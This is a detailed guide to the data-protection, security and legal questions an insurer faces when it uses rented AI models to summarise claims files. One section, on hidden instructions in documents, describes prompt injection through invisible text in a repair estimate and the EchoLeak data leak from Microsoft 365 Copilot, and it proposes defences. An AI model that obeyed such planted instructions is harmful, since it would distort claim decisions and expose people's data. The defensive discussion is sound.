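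Because of the rule, Amazon Bedrock required customers to share their data with the developers of certain models. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that this applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AWS has since dropped the requirement. It now keeps the data itself, has its own staff do any human review, and shares nothing with model developers.

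Google Cloud tells customers that they must share Fable 5 data with Anthropic, while Anthropic says that data from Fable 5 on Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. One of the two companies' pages may be out of date, and a customer with confidential files needs to find out which before sending them.

OpenAI took the opposite position in August. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), it promised to keep the option for its most capable models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Under zero data retention, the customer stores the content on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests. If it finds one, OpenAI learns the type of activity and how serious it is, but its employees can't read the prompts.

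OpenAI and Anthropic have moved closer together since Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) presented them as opposites. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, and their staff investigate the warnings. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention, which on Bedrock lasts until December 31, 2026.

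OpenAI's promise is also less firm than the August announcement suggests. In its API documentation, the company reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs or, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse, let employees read what its software flags.

The insurer can avoid most of this because it does not need the strongest models. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 are not on Anthropic's list.

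### When a court orders a supplier to keep data

A court can also order a supplier to keep data past its own deletion schedule. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and wanted it to keep ChatGPT's answers as possible evidence. The magistrate judge, Ona Wang, had earlier refused a request to preserve all of this data, but on May 13, 2025, she ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted (Wang, 2025, *Order*).

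The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and API customers without zero data retention. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu (the version for universities), or API requests under zero data retention, which left OpenAI with nothing to preserve. The order would have covered the insurer's data if the insurer had used the API on ordinary terms. OpenAI would then have kept the data for months, even though the contract promised deletion after 30 days.

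OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and then appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, but lost both times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein found it reasonable to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Most people who delete a chat surely have other reasons, but the order covered their chats too.

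The duty to preserve new data ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement between the two sides set out in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI had to keep storing what it had already saved, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. It also had to keep preserving the output of accounts linked to a list of websites, wherever their users were.

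European customers thus fared better than others in the case, but only after more than four months and because the parties agreed. Zero data retention would have protected the insurer from the first day.

### Why storage in Europe does not keep out American law

The New York order came from a private lawsuit. Criminal investigators can also obtain stored data under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law. With a warrant or another valid legal order, they can require a communications or cloud company under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever it stores that data. Congress passed the law while the Supreme Court was considering Microsoft's challenge to a warrant for emails it kept in Ireland.

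A data centre in Frankfurt therefore doesn't protect the insurer's files from US authorities if Microsoft, Google or Amazon controls them. The GDPR restricts data transfers to those authorities, so a supplier could have to break either European or American law. In June 2025, a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, a director of Microsoft France, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. He could not, but said it had never happened.

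Suppliers can offer encryption with keys that only the customer holds, so that the supplier can hand over only unreadable data. But a model normally has to read a file in plain text to summarise it, so the keys protect stored copies and not the processing, though special processors can narrow this gap. The keys may not protect every stored copy either, since Google's abuse-monitoring logs and disk cache don't use customers' keys.

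Another option is to run the service through a separate European company. AWS has set up German companies to operate its European Sovereign Cloud, with staff based in the EU. Amazon still owns them, and because the CLOUD Act depends on control, a US court might order Amazon to produce the data. Bleu, a French company that runs Microsoft's cloud software, belongs to Orange and Capgemini, so it is better separated from Microsoft. Such services may offer fewer models, so a customer would have to check which ones are available.

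Suppliers also promise to contest demands for customers' data. Microsoft said in 2020 that it would challenge every government request for a business customer's data where it had a lawful basis to do so. These promises are useful because an authority may drop or narrow a weak request, but a supplier can still lose, as OpenAI did twice in New York.

American investigators are very unlikely to want a regional European insurer's hospital letters. Zero data retention reduces the risk further because the supplier then has little to hand over. The insurer can reasonably accept the remaining risk for most files, but should record why. A firm whose clients the US government might investigate has a much stronger reason to use a European-owned supplier or host the model itself.

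### Staff who use their own accounts

None of these arrangements helps if a claims handler pastes a hospital letter into a personal chatbot account. Many employees do something like this. For their 2024 *Work Trend Index*, Microsoft and LinkedIn surveyed 31,000 people in 31 countries, and 78% of those who used AI at work had brought their own tools. Microsoft benefits from this finding because it sells approved tools. But a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people by the University of Melbourne and KPMG had similar results. Almost half of the employees admitted to using AI in ways that broke company rules, such as uploading sensitive company information to public tools.

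Neither survey shows how often the information was as sensitive as a medical record. But if one in ten of the insurer's 300 employees pasted in one claims file a week, about 1,500 files a year would leave the company without any contract to protect them. Personal accounts also have the weakest protections. Whether OpenAI may train on the chats depends on the user's own settings, and the New York order covered personal ChatGPT accounts but not Enterprise ones.

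If the insurer only bans the habit, staff will probably continue it on their private phones. The insurer will do better if it gives staff an equally convenient approved tool, tells them which files they may put into it, and blocks other tools on company computers. Automatic summaries would remove one of the main temptations.

### Checks before the insurer sends health data

The insurer should make these checks in order, because some of the later ones depend on the earlier choices.

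1. Reduce what it sends. The software can replace names, addresses and policy numbers with codes and put them back into the summary afterwards. A letter about a rare injury may still identify someone, so the insurer should go on treating the files as health data.

2. List every company that will receive the files, including any that the claims-software vendor uses. For each one, the insurer needs to know what it stores, for how long and who can read it.

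3. Choose a model that doesn't require retention. If a stronger model ever becomes necessary, the insurer should repeat all of these checks for it.

4. Get zero data retention in writing, with its exceptions. The approval has to cover the right account. Anthropic grants it separately for each organisation, and on Bedrock a setting made in one region does not apply in any other.

5. Decide about batch processing. The safest choice is to send ordinary requests overnight, which with OpenAI's 10% surcharge for European processing would cost about $290 a month instead of $145. Saving $145 a month hardly justifies storing hospital letters with a supplier. The insurer could also use batch jobs only for files without health data, but it would have to sort them reliably.

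6. Set both storage and processing to the EU, and check that the chosen model and feature support both. On OpenAI's API, scanned letters sent as images need an additional approval in Europe.

7. Test the settings with invented files. On Foundry, a property called "ContentLogging" shows the value "false" once Microsoft has switched off storage for abuse monitoring. On Bedrock, the insurer can send an invented letter to Claude Fable, which AWS should refuse if zero data retention is on. These tests prove only that the setting is active. The insurer still has to trust the supplier to follow it.

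8. Lock the settings so that a programmer can't change them by accident. AWS lets an administrator forbid any setting other than zero retention across the whole organisation.

9. Start with files that contain no health data, and add the hospital letters after a few weeks without problems. Someone should then reread the terms every three months and whenever the insurer changes models, since the rules for Fable on Bedrock changed within half a year.

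## Checking security claims and certificates

Most suppliers offer audit reports or certificates as evidence of their security. Auditors can visit a supplier's data centre, but the insurer cannot go there to check that its hospital letters are safe. These documents cover the supplier's share of the security work, and the insurer has to do the rest.

### Who secures what

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, compares renting AI models from the cloud to renting a car. The model developer is the manufacturer, the platform or application vendor is the rental company, and the customer is the driver. How much the customer has to do depends on the type of service.

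| Service | What the supplier secures | What the insurer secures |
|---|---|---|
| Rented processors | The building, the hardware and the separation between customers | The operating system, the model and all other software |
| A model through an API | Also the model and the software that runs it | API keys, account settings and the program that calls the model |
| A claims system with a model inside | Also the application and its connection to the model | Staff accounts and the files that the application can open |
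| A subscription per employee | Also the chat window or office program | Staff accounts, connected mailboxes and folders, and whatever staff paste in |

The insurer is responsible for its own accounts under every contract. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, describes "LLMJacking", in which criminals steal a company's access to a model and resell it while the company pays the bill. Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some victims lost $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. The insurer normally spends about $6 a day, and its $300 monthly cap would limit the damage, but only if the supplier enforces it rather than just sending a warning.

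The insurer is also responsible for permissions. The summarising program should be able to read new claims files and write summaries, but do nothing else. The insurer must set permissions for connected tools too. If it links a model to its email system, the supplier cannot know which messages the model should see. The insurer decides how to use the output, so it must make sure that no handler pays a claim based on a summary alone.

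A customer can't have a rented model or the machines behind it independently inspected, and so has to rely on inspections that the supplier has arranged and paid for. ISACA's comparison doesn't hold in this respect, because a driver can take a car to an independent mechanic.

### What each certificate covers

Suppliers often display the same row of badges, though the documents behind them differ a great deal.

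| Document | What it covers | Who examines the supplier | How often | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | Whether the supplier had suitable security controls on one date | An independent accounting firm | Usually once, before the first Type II report | Whether the controls work in daily use |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the controls worked over a period, typically 3 to 12 months | An independent accounting firm | Usually every year | What happened outside that period or in other systems |
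| ISO/IEC 27001 | Whether the supplier has a working system for managing security risks | A certification body | Every three years, with smaller audits each year | How individual controls did in tests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the supplier has a working system for managing the risks of AI | A certification body | The same | Whether a particular model is accurate or fair |
| FedRAMP | Whether a cloud service meets the US government's security requirements | An independent assessor and the US government | Every year, with regular checks in between | Whether the version sold to businesses is the same one |
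| HIPAA agreement | The supplier's promise to protect American patients' data | Nobody has to | No fixed schedule | Whether the supplier keeps the promise |

Unlike the others, the HIPAA agreement is a contract. The US government does not certify compliance with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. HIPAA doesn't apply to a regional European insurer, which needs a contract under the GDPR instead.

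None of these documents shows whether a model answers correctly, so the insurer still needs its own test set. SOC 2 has an optional part on whether a system processes data completely and accurately, but an auditor checking this does not grade a model's summaries of claims files. According to Fireworks AI's *Data Security*, ISO 42001 covers risk assessment, transparency and practices for reducing bias. A supplier can have all of these and still serve a faulty model. Anthropic had held an ISO 42001 certificate since January 2025, but the three errors still made Claude's answers worse that August and September.

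### How to read an audit report

A SOC 2 report is the most informative of these documents, but suppliers usually require a confidentiality agreement before customers can read it. The insurer should start with the scope, which lists the services, locations and companies the auditor examined. A large platform's latest report may not cover a new AI service.

Audit reports often leave out subcontractors too. Modular, which runs models for other companies, offers its customers a SOC 2 Type II report for 2025 through its *Trust Center*. The *Trust Center* also lists HydraHost as the source of Modular's graphics processors. An auditor can examine a subcontractor or leave it out, but must state which in the report. If Modular's auditor left HydraHost out, a customer would need a separate report on the machines that process its files.

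The dates matter as well, because a report on 2025 gives no evidence about November 2026. Suppliers often fill the gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but they write this letter themselves.

The insurer should next read the auditor's opinion and the exceptions. A "qualified" opinion means the auditor found at least one serious failing. Even a clean report can list exceptions, which are controls that failed in some of the auditor's tests. Suppose the auditor checked 25 employees who had left the supplier and found that two could still log in weeks later. That is 8% of the sample, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be from 1% to 26%. The insurer should read the supplier's explanation and ask whether those accounts could be used to open customers' data.

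Many buyers probably skip the list of customer duties, which auditors call complementary user entity controls. These duties typically include removing the accounts of staff who leave and keeping API keys secret. The auditor's conclusions depend on the customer doing everything on the list. The insurer should copy the list and assign each duty to a named employee.

An ISO certificate is a page or two long and covers only what is within its scope. The supplier can also provide a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it has left out and why. A badge on a web page is weaker evidence than the certificate or the statement. For example, AWS lists Fireworks's certificates on its online marketplace, but a third party compiles the list from what Fireworks publishes about itself.

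All this takes time, and a firm has to repeat it for each supplier. Costa notes that a company that uses models from three developers needs three security reviews, each based on a different set of certificates. A firm of 300 people has a good reason to keep its list of suppliers short.

### Breaches at AI suppliers

Fireworks AI, an American company with more than 10,000 customers, hosts open-weight models. In June 2026, it listed a SOC 2 Type II report and certificates for ISO 27001, ISO 42001 and ISO 27701, which adds privacy to ISO 27001. In *Fireworks Achieves Triple ISO Certification*, the company told businesses that the ISO certificates would speed up their own security reviews. Such certificates normally last three years, so these were probably still in force when criminals broke in twice that October.

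The first break-in became known on October 6. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the attackers stole internal credentials and used them to reach access keys that a few customers had stored with Fireworks. On October 23, criminals attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and the next day they entered Fireworks's development systems from there. The data stolen in the two incidents included billing records, parts of customers' datasets and the parameters of unfinished models.

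Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, was one of the affected customers. It had used Fireworks to sort its users' AI chats by subject. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), Fireworks first reported a leak on November 2, when it seemed to involve only invented test data. By November 8 it was clear that real chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces had leaked. Most transcripts had no name attached, but users may have typed names or passwords into the chats. Notion wrote to its affected customers on November 9, 16 days after the second break-in. Those customers had signed no agreement with Fireworks or with the cloud company that the criminals had attacked first.

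ISO 27001 requires a company to manage its risks, including those from its suppliers. A company can do that reasonably well and still suffer a break-in, so the breaches don't prove that the auditors were careless. But a buyer who took the certificates as proof of safety would have been wrong. Not storing data seems to have protected customers better. By default, Fireworks does not keep the prompts and answers from its ordinary inference service, and 杨 reports that the company found no sign that any had leaked.

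A supplier can also expose data without a break-in. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews found that 302.ai, which sells access to AI models and tools, had left 17.6 million files in exposed online storage. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that they included more than 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, though nobody has confirmed that a criminal found them. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) also lists business documents among the files.

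Before signing, the insurer should ask each supplier which other companies could access the insurer's files and how quickly the supplier would report a breach at any of those companies.

### Confidential computing

While a model processes a file in plain text, an administrator at the cloud company, or a criminal with an administrator's powers, could in principle read it too. Confidential computing aims to close this gap with the trusted execution environments that Cai and colleagues recommended for proving which model a host is running. A claims file would go through these steps:

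1. Isolation. The supplier's processor sets aside a protected virtual machine for the model and its software. The supplier can start this machine and shut it down but cannot look inside.

2. Encrypted memory. The processor encrypts everything that the protected machine holds in memory, using keys that the supplier never has. The graphics processor switches to a matching protected mode, and the chips encrypt the data they exchange.

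3. Attestation. The hardware produces a signed record of the exact software it has loaded. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so the supplier can't forge it. The insurer's program compares the record with the software it expects.

4. Release of keys. If the two match, the insurer's program releases the key that unlocks the claims file. If they don't, the file stays unreadable.

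5. Processing. The model reads the file inside the protected machine and writes the summary, which the software encrypts before sending it back.

The protection reduces speed only slightly if the supplier sets it up well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a 4% to 8% loss of output on Nvidia's H100 processors, and the loss shrank as the machine handled more requests at once or longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) found the same pattern on the newer H200. If a supplier passed on an 8% loss in full, the insurer's monthly bill of $264 (without the batch discount) would rise by about $23.

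*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that confidential computing reduced performance on Nvidia's B200 by only 1% to 3% with carefully tuned software, but by 30% to 40% with standard software. The difference arises mainly because each instruction to the graphics processor passes through an encrypted channel, which delays it by about 12 millionths of a second. In one test, the software sent 181 separate instructions at each step, and the step took 2.4 times as long as without protection. Bundling the instructions reduced the slowdown to 4%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in low figures. However, they changed only the protection between paired runs on the same machine, and Chrapek and Copik's results from ETH Zurich are fairly close to theirs.

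Neither figure shows that the protection works, because Asad and Grunseid assumed it did and measured only its overhead. They say it keeps out people with physical access to the machine, but an attack called TEE.fail, published in October 2025 by researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, undermines this claim. The researchers attached cheap equipment to a server's memory and extracted secret keys that the hardware uses for attestation. Few criminals can get into a large cloud company's data centre, so remote attacks remain the greater worry, and confidential computing still makes those much harder.

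Besides the chip's manufacturer, a customer has to trust the software inside the protected machine. The hardware will attest that the right program is running even if that program writes each claims file to a log. The customer therefore has to read the program's code or trust an expert who has.

Buyers have a limited choice of services. Google Cloud offers confidential machines with H100 processors (*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, 2026), and Microsoft has a similar type in Azure. On both, the customer has to install and run an open-weight model itself, and the insurer has no engineer to do this. Smaller companies such as Tinfoil run open-weight models on protected machines and sell access through an API. That would suit the insurer's skills better, but the insurer would have to check a young company's finances as well as its security. If a supplier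 advertises "confidential AI", the insurer should ask whether customers can verify the attestation themselves, because otherwise it would have to take the supplier's word for it.

### Leaks between customers and over the network

Researchers have also found ways to learn something about customers' requests without breaking into a supplier or cracking its encryption. So far, these methods have revealed much less than a stolen database would.

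Prompt caching makes responses faster and cheaper, but if customers share a cache, a fast response can reveal that someone else has recently sent text with the same beginning. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 suppliers in September and October 2024 and found caches shared between customers at seven. Response times distinguished cached text from new text with an average precision of 70% to 100%, where guessing would score about 50%. At OpenAI and Microsoft, the shared caches belonged to a model used for searching text. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within one organisation. After Gu and colleagues notified the suppliers, at least five made changes, such as ending the sharing between organisations.

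An outsider could use a shared cache only to confirm a guess about how a hospital letter begins, so the insurer's risk was always small. The insurer should still ask for written confirmation that its cache is separate from other customers'.

Network traffic can also reveal what a conversation is about, because encryption hides the words of an answer but not the size and timing of the pieces in which it arrives. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained software to recognise from these patterns when someone was asking a chatbot about one topic, the legality of money laundering. For 17 of the 28 models they tested, they estimated that an eavesdropper could pick out a fifth of the conversations on that topic without a false alarm, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it. They extrapolated from fewer than 12,000 questions on other topics, which is too few to rule out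 occasional false alarms.

OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced fixes by October 2025, while some other suppliers declined or did not reply. OpenAI and Microsoft add random padding to each piece of an answer. In a test on one of Microsoft's models, the padding lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, on a measure that combines how many target conversations it finds with how often it is right. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, think this is probably enough to make the attack impractical for now, but the remaining score is high enough to leave the question open.

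*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) analysed 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open-weight models. Using the traffic alone, the researchers' software identified the model 97.7% of the time. It also identified which of six kinds of task the user had set, such as summarising or writing code, 76.7% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. A real eavesdropper would probably do worse, because the researchers ran the models on their own server, used only 60 different prompts and gave the software a complete list of the possible answers.

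An eavesdropper would gain little from learning that an insurer summarises documents. The insurer can also avoid most of the leak by switching off streaming, which sends an answer piece by piece as the model writes it. The summaries are written overnight, when nobody is watching them appear, so the supplier can send each one whole. An eavesdropper could then learn little beyond the summary's length and how long it took to write.

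### Instructions hidden in documents

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone hides instructions to a model in a document that the model will read. For example, a claimant could send the insurer a repair estimate with a line of white text on a white background, telling the model to describe the damage as severe. The handler wouldn't see the line, but the model would receive it with the rest of the text and might follow it.

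The weakness arises because the insurer's instructions and the claimant's document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model cannot reliably distinguish the parts it should follow. Developers train their models to ignore instructions embedded in documents, which helps but does not always work. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely.

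A certified service has the same weakness. Auditors check whether the supplier keeps intruders out of its systems, but here the insurer itself sends the hostile text, in a file from an authorised account. Confidential computing doesn't help either, because the protected machine would process the hidden line along with the rest of the file. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, although Microsoft's office cloud had held ISO 27001 certification for years. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant leak data from the recipient's files, even if the recipient never clicked on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had not affected any customers.

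The damage depends mostly on what the model can do. The insurer's summariser has no tools and handles each file in a separate request, so a hostile document can only spoil the summary of its own claim, though that could still lead to an inflated payment. An agent that could also look up other claims and send emails would be far more dangerous, because a line hidden in a document might cause it to email one claimant's hospital letter to another. If the insurer builds such an agent, it should limit each run to one customer's records, block messages to outside addresses and have a person approve every payment.

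Before the model summarises a document, the insurer can remove much of the hidden text, for instance by converting each page to an image and reading only the visible text. The nightly program that compares accident dates with the claims system would catch some altered facts. The insurer can also add 100 invented files with hidden instructions to its test set and count how often the model follows them. Even if it never does, the true rate for similar attacks could be as high as 3%, and a determined fraudster would keep trying different wording.

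## Dividing legal responsibility and reading the contract

If a model's summary leaves out an injury and the claims handler pays too little, the claimant will complain to the insurer, not to the company that runs the model. Data protection law, the EU's AI Act, liability law and the insurer's contract with that company determine how much of the loss the insurer can pass on. The contract usually matters most, and suppliers' standard terms let customers pass on very little.

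### Who answers for the personal data

The GDPR puts most duties on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data only on the controller's instructions. Organisations that make these decisions together are joint controllers. AI suppliers usually call themselves processors, which leaves the customer responsible for most of what happens to the data.

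Cobbe and Singh (2021) disputed this label in *Artificial Intelligence as a Service*, which analyses suppliers' position in EU law. They argued that suppliers are often joint controllers with their customers for parts of the processing. They also argued that suppliers have no protection from liability when customers use a service illegally, which may help explain why suppliers' terms forbid so many uses.

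*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that a supplier that uses customers' data to improve its own service has its own purpose, so it is probably a controller for that use, whatever its terms say. The EU's highest court has consistently held that the facts outweigh the contract. But a customer who wants to challenge the role the contract gives the supplier needs a lawsuit or a regulator's investigation, and few small firms would start either.

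The same standard terms place other risks on customers. Cobbe and colleagues write that suppliers offer these terms on a take-it-or-leave-it basis, disclaim responsibility for what happens when their services are used, and reserve the right to change or withdraw those services at will.

The point about improving services applies to fewer contracts now, because the large suppliers promise not to train on business customers' data by default. However, monitoring for misuse raises the same question, as Javadi and colleagues noted. Anthropic's retention rule for Claude Fable is a recent example.

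The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, took the argument further in its *Generative AI fifth call for evidence* in August 2024. The developer of a closed model chooses its training data, design and safeguards, which partly determine how the model will later process a customer's data. A customer that can't see or change these choices may not fully control the processing, so the ICO thought joint controllership likely. One of its examples is very close to the insurer's case: a law firm uses a language model to summarise legal documents. The firm clearly decides the purpose and setting, but with a closed model it may have little say over other decisions about the processing.

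The ICO's *Allocating controllership across the generative AI supply chain* summarises 16 responses. Technology companies and trade bodies mostly disagreed that developers are controllers when customers use a model, saying that developers have too little influence over that use. One company argued that joint controllership creates confusion and that clear contracts would work better. A trade body warned that the stronger party could push its duties onto the weaker one. The law firm Cripps proposed a new, lighter role, the "minority controller", for suppliers that play a small part.

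The ICO kept its position but put more weight on the facts of each case. It firmly rejected an industry argument that customers also benefit when a developer uses their data to improve its models, so the developer remains a processor.

For plain summaries under zero data retention, the suppliers seem to have the better case that they are processors. The insurer chooses the files, writes the instructions and decides what to do with the result, while the supplier keeps nothing. The ICO accepts that some closed models can run under a processor agreement, but almost none could if design choices made years earlier were enough to make the developer a controller.

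The ICO's view doesn't bind an EU insurer, though British law on this point is nearly the same. France's regulator, the CNIL, also gives more weight to who really makes the decisions than to contract labels in its June 2025 guidance, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary, *National Commission on Informatics and Liberty adopted guidance*. Under the CNIL's *AI system development*, a supplier is a controller if it receives only a goal from its customer and designs the system itself. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, takes a similar case-by-case approach to training data in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) promised joint guidelines with the European Commission during 2026 on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together.

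The table applies these views to the insurer. The first four rows follow the ICO's own breakdown, and the last follows from its reasoning.

| Use of personal data | Insurer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Training the original model | No role | Controller |
| Summarising claims files | Controller | Processor, or joint controller if the insurer has too little influence |
| Fine-tuning a private version for the insurer | Controller | Processor or joint controller |
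| Training later models on the insurer's files | Controller for handing over the files | Separate controller |
| Storing and reading files to detect misuse | Controller for sending the files | Probably a controller |

The insurer is the controller for its summaries in every case, so it remains responsible even if it wins the argument about labels, but winning can make a second company answerable to claimants. Under the GDPR, a claimant can demand full compensation from any company responsible for part of the damage, and that company can then recover the others' shares from them.

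The CNIL's *AI checklist* (2026) tells organisations to settle each party's role and put it in a contract. The insurer should also ask the supplier to list everything it does with the files for its own purposes. Alston & Bird's *EU regulators outline GDPR requirements for AI web scraping* points out that regulators can take action against firms that fail to assess models they get from others, so the insurer should keep a short record of how it checked the model.

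### Why responsibility is hard to trace

An insurer that buys a claims system that uses an AI model may depend on the software vendor, a cloud platform and a model developer. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point, often only one or two steps away, beyond which a company can't see who else is involved. The Notion users whose chats leaked through Fireworks AI also couldn't see who else was involved.

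Three features of these chains make it hard to assign blame. Each company controls only its own part, so no one controls the whole. The chain also changes, sometimes from one request to the next, because software may send different inputs to different services. Finally, faults pass down the chain. If a model understates women's injuries, every product built on it can do the same, and a customer who notices may be unable to find out where the fault began.

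Cobbe and colleagues also conclude that often nobody knows enough to assess the risks reliably, because developers don't know each customer's setting and customers can't see inside the model. That is probably too pessimistic for a narrow task. The insurer can use its own test set to check how many injuries the summaries miss, which is the risk that matters most to its claimants.

They suggest tracking data flows and requiring suppliers to find out what their customers do, though such checks may reveal only another step or two of the supply chain. The insurer also has reason to map the chain because people have a right to know who received their personal data, and a claimant could ask at any time. Buying directly from a developer or platform shortens the list of recipients and leaves fewer companies to blame one another.

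### Roles under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines its own roles. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system in its work. As Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows, the Act covers providers that sell in the EU wherever they are based, so it applies to the American developers.

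Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, have had to:

- keep technical documentation,
- give firms that build on the model information about its abilities and limits,
- have a policy for complying with copyright law, and
- publish a summary of the training data.

Providers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

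The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and take a model off the EU market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the insurer, this means the Commission can now examine the inside of a model, which customers can't do, but it could also make the model unavailable.

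The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, also widened the powers of the Commission's AI Office. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the office generally supervises AI systems, such as ChatGPT, made by the company that developed the model or by another company in its group. National authorities still supervise customers outside the group, so the insurer would deal with a regulator in its own country even if it used ChatGPT.

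If the insurer buys a finished claims system, the vendor is the provider and the insurer is the deployer. If the insurer writes its own program around an API, it is probably both, because the Act also treats a company that develops a system for its own use as a provider. Having both roles adds little work as long as the system is not high-risk. The insurer should still check the provider's duty to mark generated text in a form that software can detect, which has exceptions for tools that only assist with editing or barely change the meaning of the text. It should also ask its supplier whether the API already adds such marks.

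All deployers must take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Under the Omnibus, they no longer have to ensure a particular level of knowledge, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. An hour's training on the errors that handlers found in the test set would be a sensible start.

### When a customer becomes a provider

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and a customer can take on the provider's share of them in three ways:

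1. Rebranding. The insurer puts its own name on a high-risk system that another company has already put on the market.

2. Substantial modification. It changes a high-risk system in a way that the original provider did not plan for and that affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements or what it is for.

3. A change of purpose. It uses an ordinary system, such as a general chatbot, for a high-risk task.

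The third is the easiest to do by accident. Cobbe and colleagues criticised this rule when the Act was still a proposal, arguing that a customer would have to meet requirements on training and testing that only the developer could meet, and might simply pretend to comply. The final Act addresses part of this objection, since model providers now have duties of their own and the original provider of the system normally has to help. But a provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly ruling out high-risk uses in advance, which leaves the customer in the position that Cobbe and colleagues described.

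A customer that fine-tunes a general-purpose model can also become the provider of a new model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines set the threshold for the computing power used in fine-tuning at one third of that used to train the original model. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is one third of 10²³ calculations for an ordinary general-purpose model and one third of 10²⁵ for a model in the most powerful group.

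The insurer would stay far below either figure. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token:

training calculations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the insurer fine-tuned a model on 2,000 claims files with good summaries, at 4,500 tokens each, and ran through them three times, for a total of 27 million tokens. For a model with a trillion parameters, this would take about 1.6 × 10²⁰ calculations, roughly 1/200 of the lower threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would be responsible only for its modification.

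### Claims summaries and health premiums

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists systems that affect access to essential services, such as credit-scoring systems, as one high-risk group. The Act itself also lists systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance, but not systems that summarise claims or price car and home insurance. The insurer's summariser is therefore not high-risk if handlers use the summaries only to process claims.

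This could change without any change to the software. Suppose the insurer also sells health cover, and an underwriter starts using the claims summaries to decide how much to charge customers at renewal. The insurer would have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one and become its provider. Before using the system this way, the insurer would need a risk management process, technical documentation, automatic logs, evidence of accuracy, a formal assessment that the system complies with the Act, and an entry in an EU database.

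As the deployer, the insurer would also have to assign trained people to oversee the system, keep logs for at least six months, tell customers that the system is being used and assess its effects on their fundamental rights. All this would be difficult and expensive for a rented model that the insurer can't inspect. The insurer could buy a pricing system from a vendor that takes on the provider's duties, but it would still have the deployer's duties. The simplest protection is a written rule that nobody may use the summaries for pricing, with access rights that prevent underwriters from seeing them.

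The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2, 2025 | The first bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for providers of new general-purpose models |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission's powers over those models, and most transparency duties |
| December 2, 2026 | Marking of generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
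| August 2, 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses, including life and health insurance pricing |
| August 2, 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

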